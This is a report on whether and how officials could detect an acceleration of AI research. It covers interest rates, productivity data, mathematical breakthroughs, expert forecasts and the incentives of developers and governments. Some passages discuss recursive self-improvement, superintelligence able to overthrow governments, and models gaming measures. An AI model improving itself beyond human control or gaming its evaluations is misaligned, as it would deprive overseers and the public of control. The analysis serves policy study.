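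Historical evidence supports a link between growth and real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues also used forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. But the periods in the first comparison overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate periods would, and no country in either set has grown at close to 30% a year.

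In the blog post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low rates may have other explanations. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that growth wouldn't reduce the urge to save if AI kept inventing new things worth buying, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. Uncertainty also makes people save more, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, whose model allows for differences between households. In the model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Yet Maresca had argued in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025)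 that competition for wealth could push rates up well before transformative AI arrived. Because reasonable models can give opposite results, officials shouldn't draw firm conclusions from either a rise or a fall in rates.

Investors also can't price in evidence they haven't seen. Until companies publish test scores for their unreleased models, bond traders know no more about the pace of research than officials do.

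### Why yields rose in 2026

Government bond yields rose in 2026 and were close to their highest for two decades in several advanced economies, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November. The Bank attributed this partly to war in the Middle East, which had raised energy prices, and to investors' worries about public debt. It said AI investment was also increasing the demand for capital, which may have pushed up real rates around the world. In Britain, yields rose mainly because investors expected the central bank to set higher rates, while fiscal and political uncertainty played a larger part in France.

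Borrowing for AI can raise interest rates even if no investor expects AI to transform the economy. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the large cloud companies' AI-related bonds would exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. A boom that ends in disappointment would therefore, at least for a while, push up rates in much the same way as one that ends in a crunch period.

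Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth should increase companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing. In 2026, investors repeatedly changed their minds about what AI companies would earn. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank of England still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls.

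The Bank's main concern was that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place was more likely to spread. This could make a crunch period harder to recognise, because a company can run short of cash while its research is speeding up. AI shares could therefore crash during an acceleration, and officials might take the crash as proof that the acceleration was hype.

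### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus set six tests for whether computing was about to make the whole economy grow explosively. He concluded that this "economic singularity" was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of these tests every month. The table gives its results for 1 July 2026.

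| Test | What an approaching singularity would require | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Machines can easily take the place of workers | No timely estimates |
| Productivity | Productivity grows faster and faster | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | The share that goes to owners, not workers, heads towards 100% | Rising, as it was before |
| Capital compared with output | Capital grows faster than output | Left out, because very productive machines could have the opposite effect |
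| Information capital | Computers and software become a larger share of all capital | Rising |
| Uncounted productivity | Official statistics miss more and more growth | No regular measure |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. It rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The real interest rate was one of the four mild indicators, though the lab rated it neutral in another edition of its tracker.

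These ratings probably make the change look bigger than it is. An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it falls in the top fifth of the range predicted from older data, so two or three of the twelve should qualify by chance. The lab also compares recent figures with 2010 levels and deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising before modern AI existed. Nordhaus had also found capital's share rising, but calculated that at that rate explosive growth was about a century away.

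Productivity would be the most convincing of the six tests, but statisticians need a long time to measure it well. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted jobs that March by 911,000, or 0.6%. If output stayed the same, that correction alone would raise output per worker by 0.6%, when productivity normally grows by about 2% a year. A correction to the job count can therefore create an apparent surge, which later corrections to output can remove.

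### Office jobs and young workers

Office employment ought to fall if AI were replacing office workers, but American employers also had other reasons to cut back after the pandemic. Many had overhired during it, and interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which hurt technology and finance in particular. The causes can also combine, since companies already cutting back may have found that AI let them manage without new staff.

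Data on individual workers provide better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used the records of a large American payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. They allowed for changes that affected all of an employer's staff, so a bad year for the employer can't explain the result. But later that year the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American jobs was not changing unusually fast. The two results are compatible because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

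Even proof that AI was replacing office workers would not show that research had sped up. Employers can only use models that a developer has released, and they could take years to make full use of today's models even if AI never improved again.

### Why research could speed up first

The companies where a crunch period would begin are too small to move national statistics. The $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025 was about 0.06% of American output. If that research had been twice as productive, and statisticians had counted every dollar of the gain, American output would have risen by 0.06%, which is a tenth of the correction to the job count in percentage terms.

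Statisticians would not count the gain in any case. They value a company's in-house research at cost, because nobody buys it. If Larkfield made twice as many discoveries on the same budget, its measured output would stay the same until it sold something better.

Employment data would be no more revealing. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, while the official estimate of the monthly change in American jobs has a margin of error of more than 100,000. Both companies could replace their entire research staff with AI without any visible effect on the national figures.

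The rest of the economy has to wait for better models and then learn to use them. Larkfield's research speeds up in February. Its next model might finish training in the autumn and reach customers that winter. Employers would spend much of the following year learning how to use it. Reliable productivity figures would come later still, and in Cotra's default picture the crunch period would be over by then.

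Economic data would be much more useful if Christiano is right that weaker AI will transform the economy before the strongest systems arrive. Productivity would then surge years before the most dangerous decisions, giving officials plenty of warning. The figures for July 2026 show no surge, so either the crunch period is still some way off or it will begin without one.

The delays in this table are rough estimates, counted from when research speeds up.

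| Signal | Who can see it | Delay | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips moved from customers to research | The company | Days or weeks | One unusually large training run |
| Price of renting chips | Anyone who rents them | Weeks or months | Demand from customers, or a shortage |
| Real interest rates and share prices | Everyone | None if investors foresee the change, otherwise months or years | Public debt, energy prices, borrowing for data centres |
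| Chip sales and orders | Everyone, from company accounts | Months, and possibly no change at all | Expected growth in customers |
| Research computing compared with staff | The company, and sometimes the press | Immediate inside, up to 18 months outside | Cautious hiring, or larger training runs |
| Revenue | Investors and the press | Several months, after a release | Wider use of existing models, or accounting rules |
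| New data centres | Anyone who buys satellite images | One to two years | Expected growth in customers |
| Employment | Everyone | A year or more, then revisions | Interest rates, earlier overhiring |
| Productivity | Everyone | Two years or more, then revisions | A business recovery, or corrected job counts |

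## Why do experts draw different conclusions from the same results?

If economic data arrive too late, officials will have to ask experts what the latest AI research results mean, and the experts will give different answers. They seldom disagree for long about the results themselves. But to make a forecast from a solved problem or a faster coder, they have to assume something about what comes next, and their assumptions differ.

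### Failed puzzles and a gold medal

In the summer of 2025, two results about six weeks apart seemed to point in opposite directions. In June, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones, even when the researchers told them the method. Sceptics took this as evidence that the models only imitated reasoning.

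Alex Lawsen argued in a short reply, written with Claude's help, that the test was at fault. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and a model that had to write out every move would reach its text limit before finishing. He also pointed out that some of the other puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a program that would produce the moves, they could write one. Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but the text limit can't explain every failure, because some models already failed at about ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves. The models could find the procedure but, like most people, couldn't follow it for a thousand moves without a mistake. The remaining disagreement was about whether to call that "reasoning".

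In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each scored 35 out of 42 points within the contest's time limits, just enough for a gold medal. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records had given such a result a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Sceptics replied that a talented teenager can solve such problems in a few hours, and that neither model had solved the hardest one. They assumed that skill at contest problems would not soon carry over to problems nobody had solved.

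That assumption turned out to be wrong. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the solution took 88 hours. Any weakness the Apple puzzles had exposed didn't prevent later models from doing research mathematics.

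### What is a proof worth?

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration objecting to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. It came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). In the text, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the medallists fully agreed that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. But they value a solution mainly as a sign that somebody has understood something new, and other mathematicians then spend years making the new ideas teachable. A rushed solution may produce neither new understanding nor ideas that students can learn.

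Other mathematicians accepted the same proofs but drew different conclusions. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that there was a crisis, but objected that many mathematicians, including him, want understanding mainly as a means to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind was more positive, arguing in one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery.

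Five days after the declaration, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and said none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) explained that mathematicians can judge the speed of AI progress for themselves, so nobody can dismiss their concern as company hype.

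An official who heard only that 25 Fields medallists had criticised AI in mathematics could easily have thought they doubted its abilities. The Next Web reported that the Leiden Declaration, another statement by mathematicians, had told policymakers in June "Don't believe the hype" because companies had a commercial incentive to overstate their products' abilities. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, endorsed both declarations. His endorsements were consistent because the Leiden Declaration warned about advertising, while the medallists' declaration was about proofs that he could check.

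### Is AI research like proving theorems?

The proofs are evidence about a crunch period only if AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI is good at. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks AI research needs these abilities even less than mathematics does, because developers mostly want to know whether a method works, which they can find out by trying it. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, someone could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

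Cindy Wu objected that somebody first has to decide what to measure, and that turning a vague aim into a measure that models can't game is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggested several measures, including a model's loss on text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also described a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering text and generating more of it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

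Patel's study makes it more plausible that AI could take over much of the work, but it doesn't resolve Wu's objection. Around half of the progress among the open models that Ivanov studied didn't show up in loss, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. AI might therefore do most of the work of improving models on a given measure, while people still have to decide what to measure.

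Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic disagreed in a different way. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) listed the redactions and the wide range of estimates but still thought the central finding significant, partly because METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) treated the same finding as part of an investment boom, and pointed to METR's close ties to the industry and to the missing evidence. Salvaggio also said Anthropic had commissioned the assessment, though METR took no payment for it. Both had the same public figures, so a reader's conclusion depends largely on how far they trust METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can see.

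### Four pictures of automation

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits to discuss the automation of AI research. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. They kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four of these pictures.

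| Picture | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of research, until people do almost none | AI makes research 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive |
| Fizzle | Also a growing share | Each improvement yields too little to sustain the next, so progress levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | Only some tasks, such as coding and running experiments | The remaining tasks hold everything up, and the pace stays manageable |
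| Expanding pie | One task after another, while people keep finding new ones that AI can't do | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science. If a program spends half its time on one step, making that step infinitely fast only doubles the program's speed.

Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence may not settle which camp is right, because each can explain away results that seem to contradict its view. When the workshop met, for example, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. The camps also disagree about what it would mean if AI automated many tasks quickly. Those who expect fast progress think it would then automate the rest even faster. Those who expect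 slow progress reply that the first tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI would only have reached the next obstacle sooner.

### One doubling, two forecasts

Suppose Larkfield's researchers spend half their time on code and half on choosing and interpreting experiments. A new model doubles their coding speed, as two engineers, Maya and Tom, had both predicted. Maya thinks later models will also learn to choose experiments, while Tom thinks they won't.

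| Coding speed | Hours for the same research | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 56.25 | 1.78 |
| Instant | 50 | 2 |

Maya sees the first half of the job disappearing and expects the second half to follow. Tom sees research approaching a limit of twice its old speed. Both expected every row of this table, so neither has a reason to change their mind. Only a result that isn't in the table, such as a model that chooses experiments well, could show which of them is right. Even then, Tom might find that people had moved on to a new task that AI couldn't do, which is the expanding pie.

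Suppose Tom gives a runaway acceleration a 20% chance and Maya gives it 60%. If the doubling was equally likely with or without such an acceleration, neither should change their estimate. If the doubling was one and a half times as likely with an acceleration as without, Tom should move to 27% and Maya to 69%. Both would be more worried, but their estimates would be slightly further apart.

Evidence about the harder tasks would be more useful, but Toner and colleagues warn that it may come late. They describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering, through conducting experiments and having ideas, to strategy and leadership. AI may show little sign of progress on the top rung until shortly before it can do everything. They suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs and whether researchers keep finding new work that only people can do.

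### Who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast because it had put numbers on its expectations. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. By April, Kokotajlo's central date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the group's forecasts hardly changed.

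Then METR published its assessment, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. That put Anthropic five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They called METR's report the biggest single reason for their new forecast.

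The group was right to take such a surprise seriously, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt its model. The group looked for the reason the model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion. One of its new estimates uses only the runs of the old model that reach 1.7 by November, which give a median date of February 2027 for AI that could replace a company's researchers. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All of these dates could be too early if Anthropic's true pace was at the bottom of METR's range. If the pace was 1.3 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.24 times, which is what Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

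Mowshowitz found it odd that so many specialists were surprised, since people at the companies had been saying publicly for months that progress was speeding up. Many forecasters had apparently discounted those statements until an outside organisation confirmed them.

Early in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks models can't learn on the job as people do, and says GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. But this weakness now matters less to him, because he thinks AI with a narrow talent for AI research could produce successors without it.

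Paul Christiano, who predicted in 2018 that AI would transform the economy gradually, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Who did not

Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, has seen the same year's developments and still puts his median date for full automation at 2040. He expects AI to keep improving, and thinks that by the end of 2027 it will beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether better AI could keep speeding up research for a long time with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely in the next three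 years. METR's finding doesn't disprove his view, because the supply of chips was growing throughout the period METR studied.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, have defended a broader form of scepticism since April 2025, when they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

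In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said in July that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September Anthropic published a chart showing that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and projected that AI could replace researchers in late 2027. Narayanan argued that the same chart doesn't imply this, because a company can delegate tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and can automate the process without making faster progress. He pointed out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster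 and still need people. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, while people do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks.

METR's assessment, published after Narayanan wrote this, weakens one part of his argument, because delegation at Anthropic does seem to have come with faster progress, at least on well-specified tasks. It doesn't weaken his prediction about people's remaining work, but that prediction will look doubtful if AI starts to run whole research projects and Anthropic's results don't suffer.

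### How far apart are the experts?

These people are unusually public about their opinions, so surveys give a better idea of the range. In the largest, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view. A majority thought there was at least about an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of machines doing nearly all research.

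The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a panel of more than 300 experts since 2025. In its first results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so less than a year after the institute published that forecast. Together with the Olympiad forecasts, this suggests that experts have tended to underestimate AI in mathematics, though it doesn't follow that they make the same mistake about the wider economy.

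Officials cannot settle the disagreement simply by listening to whoever has forecast best. When the institute checked its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relation between how accurate people's short-run forecasts had been and how dangerous they thought AI would become. Optimists and pessimists had both underestimated progress.

### Do governments need a consensus?

A government can make some decisions while experts still disagree. Suppose it would be worth paying for better measurement if the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years were above 5%, and worth pausing AI development if the chance were above 30%. Officials could then fund the measurement without deciding whether Erdil's estimate of 20% or Kokotajlo's of more than 50% is right, but a pause would be worthwhile only if they accepted Kokotajlo's. Erdil did in fact think it too early to pause. Participants in the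 CSET workshop differed widely on how likely extreme scenarios were, but agreed that they were possible and warranted preparation now.

Officials mostly need to know how wide the disagreement is and which assumption it depends on. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, comes closest to providing this. About a hundred experts write it, and some thirty countries nominate advisers. The report summarises the evidence and the disputes without recommending policies, so governments that want different policies can all use it.

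The International AI Safety Report's main weakness during a crunch period would be its slowness. Work on the first edition finished in December 2024, but before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that were so much better than earlier models' that Bengio had to add a note about them. Since October 2025, the project has published short updates between editions. The second edition appeared in February 2026, nine months before METR reported on Anthropic.

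Faster updates would still rely on what companies make public. If the writers summarised METR's assessment today, they could report how widely its estimates varied, but not how METR had interpreted the redacted evidence. A few of them would need to read the full version in confidence and tell governments whether they disagreed less after reading it.

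## Who gains from exaggerating or denying the shift?

Experts who read the redacted evidence would still have to convince people who doubted their motives. Almost everyone who could say whether AI research has sped up would gain or lose from the answer. People tend to pair the claim that AI will soon build its own successors with the claim that this is dangerous, but someone can have an interest in promoting the first and denying the second. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if its customers expect enormous progress, but fewer if governments slow that progress.

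### What a developer gains

A developer that seems close to automating its research can more easily raise money and recruit people who want to be there when it happens. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about recursive self-improvement, quotes the analyst Michael Spencer as saying that the latest very large seed investments went to start-ups focused on this trend. A developer can also gain influence, because lawmakers may turn to AI companies for advice if they agree with Anthropic's chief executive, who complained in June 2026 that politics moves far too slowly for AI (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). That month Anthropic was planning to talk to lawmakers about recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

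Anthropic was also competing with OpenAI to sell shares first. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts thought that being first could be decisive because there might not be enough investor demand for two such large offerings.

But a developer can also gain by saying little. It may avoid regulation and public alarm, and if someone later sues, there is less evidence that it knew of a danger. It may also avoid having to keep its own promises. Anthropic's policy calls for extra precautions once the company decides it has met its acceleration threshold, so Anthropic had a reason to decide it had not.

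Both kinds of motive can shape the same document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the core business plan in Anthropic's October prospectus was to "close the loop" of self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Yet he thought the company played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound as normal as possible.

### What the companies have said

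Leading developers have all talked about self-improvement, but with very different degrees of confidence.

| Developer | What it said | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2025: an AI agent had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. January 2026: its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it was unclear whether the loop could close without people. | Google's advertising business was already paying for much of its research. |
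| Meta | July 2025: Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had seen "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves. | Meta was offering AI researchers enormous pay packages. |
| Alibaba | September 2025: its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a final stage in which AI improves itself and surpasses people. | Wu announced that Alibaba would spend more on AI than it had planned. |
| OpenAI | October 2025: Sam Altman set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. | OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. |
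| Anthropic | May 2026: its co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. | Anthropic filed for a share sale the following month. |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark's forecast. Google DeepMind, the most cautious company, had the least need to impress investors, so its caution is consistent with its incentives. But it was also the only company in the table to report a measurement, and people who measure something often make smaller claims about it.

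In a December 2025 post, according to Axios, OpenAI also described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. Chen Deli of the Chinese developer DeepSeek warned in November 2025 that AI might take over most human work in 10 to 20 years. His forecast is much slower than Clark's and is about jobs rather than research.

### Two ways to be sued

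Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement misstates an important fact or omits a required one. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, so even an unlikely catastrophe may count as important.

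Suppose Larkfield sells shares in June, a month after its analysts' memo. If its prospectus omits the acceleration and the government then restricts its models because of it, the shares will fall and buyers may sue Larkfield for hiding a risk. The shares will also fall if Larkfield announces that its research has doubled in speed and the next model disappoints, and buyers may then sue it for inflating its prospects. Regulators watch for inflated claims too. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

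Lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer a long list of things that "may" happen. But a company can also be sued for warning that something may happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned about security problems in general without revealing one it had found in its social network, Google+. Such a ruling would give any company a reason to replace a warning with an admission, as Anthropic did on 2 November when it changed a statement that it might miss an acceleration to say that it had missed one. The admission is still informative, but Anthropic may have made it to limit its liability rather than to be candid.

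The law also limits how far a company can promote a share sale before it files publicly. In its notice of 1 June, Anthropic (2026) said little more than that it had submitted a draft, and cited Rule 135, which permits only a bare announcement. A company that goes quiet in the months before a sale may be following legal advice.

### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

Three days after that notice, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* and suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company, then worth $965 billion, of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good they are dangerous. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) points out that within a fortnight OpenAI and Anthropic both issued warnings, released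 their most powerful models and filed to go public.

The charge comes from both the left and Wall Street. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds worth a huge share of society's resources, and that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, gave four reasons for calling the companies' appeals to slow down self-serving. 梦瑶 (2026), in *A社“AI末日”资本黑手被揪出*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports them:

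- Current models aren't dangerous enough to justify a slowdown.
- The companies already in front would benefit most from one.
- A share sale needs hype, and "we are so powerful that we may be dangerous" is hype.
- If progress slows anyway, the companies can say that they chose to slow down.

Some financial analysts agree that the alarm can help AI companies. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". If AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors feared the alarm could backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company.

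Anthropic's defenders reply that it has suffered for its views. In June Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, boasted of expelling the company "forever", and his department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). The State of AI, a small news site, adds that no underwriter wants headlines in which its client's alignment lead says there is no plan. It also notes that most headlines left out a caveat from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

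Anthropic's history is better evidence of its sincerity than the Pentagon's hostility, which was over military uses of Claude and not over warnings about self-improvement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had a safety team before it had a product. A share sale in 2026 therefore can't explain why it began to worry, though it could explain the timing and wording of particular warnings. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw both "some marketing" and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June post, which seems about right.

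Anthropic's critics have a stronger case about what it has promised. It said it would pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The State of Brand, a marketing trade site, objects that the systems for verifying this don't exist and could take more than a decade to build, so the pledge didn't really constrain Anthropic before its share sale.

Anthropic, though, has not behaved like a company trying to create hype about the pace of its own research. In June it warned that its productivity figures were probably too high. In August it told the public only that the speedup was "less than a factor of 2", whereas a company trying to impress investors would have said "nearly double".

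### What governments gain

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, President Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He also claimed that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Trump might find the warnings unwelcome because he sees the AI boom as his own achievement, and it has brought him a booming stock market, a wave of construction and a lead over China (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). Stocks had slipped that morning because a slowdown could reduce demand for chips and building materials. Trump said in a call that data centres "make people wealthy" (The Jerusalem Post, *'China, Democrats hoax'*).

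The call was to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Huang praised the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower but thought the panic had created a false choice.

Both men dismissed the danger, but neither denied that AI research had sped up. The White House adviser David Sacks came closer to doing so in August 2025, when he wrote that "doomer" predictions of AI rapidly improving itself had been wrong. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes that look premature. By September 2026 Sacks was telling CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections.

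A government's actions may reveal more about its beliefs than its leader's posts do. In June Trump's administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and in September Trump said it had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. That is hard to reconcile with the claim of a hoax, although the government's feud with Anthropic may partly explain it.

Officials can also exaggerate, especially when they want money for an AI race. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later Trump ordered a national effort to use AI in science and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. If officials learned of a real acceleration, they might keep it secret to protect an advantage over China, or to avoid blame for having done nothing.

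Chinese leaders have been less definite in public. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, which does not commit the government to a view on how soon AI will transform research. The government's interests are also mixed. If Chinese officials accept that American research is accelerating, they have an argument for spending more on chips, but also for an international slowdown that could leave Chinese companies permanently behind.

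### Shares, reputations and causes

Individual employees who own shares in an AI developer have a financial reason not to say anything that might worry investors. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, but Nolan reports that its value soon slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, shares worth $1 million on the first day would be worth about $570,000.

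Some people speak out anyway. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let its former employees keep their shares. Both men were almost certainly sincere, but they could still be mistaken.

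Kokotajlo now has a public reputation for expecting rapid progress, and he has an interest in protecting it, as do people who have spent years calling AI overhyped. The AI Futures Project reduces this problem by publishing how its old predictions turned out, including those that overestimated the pace of progress.

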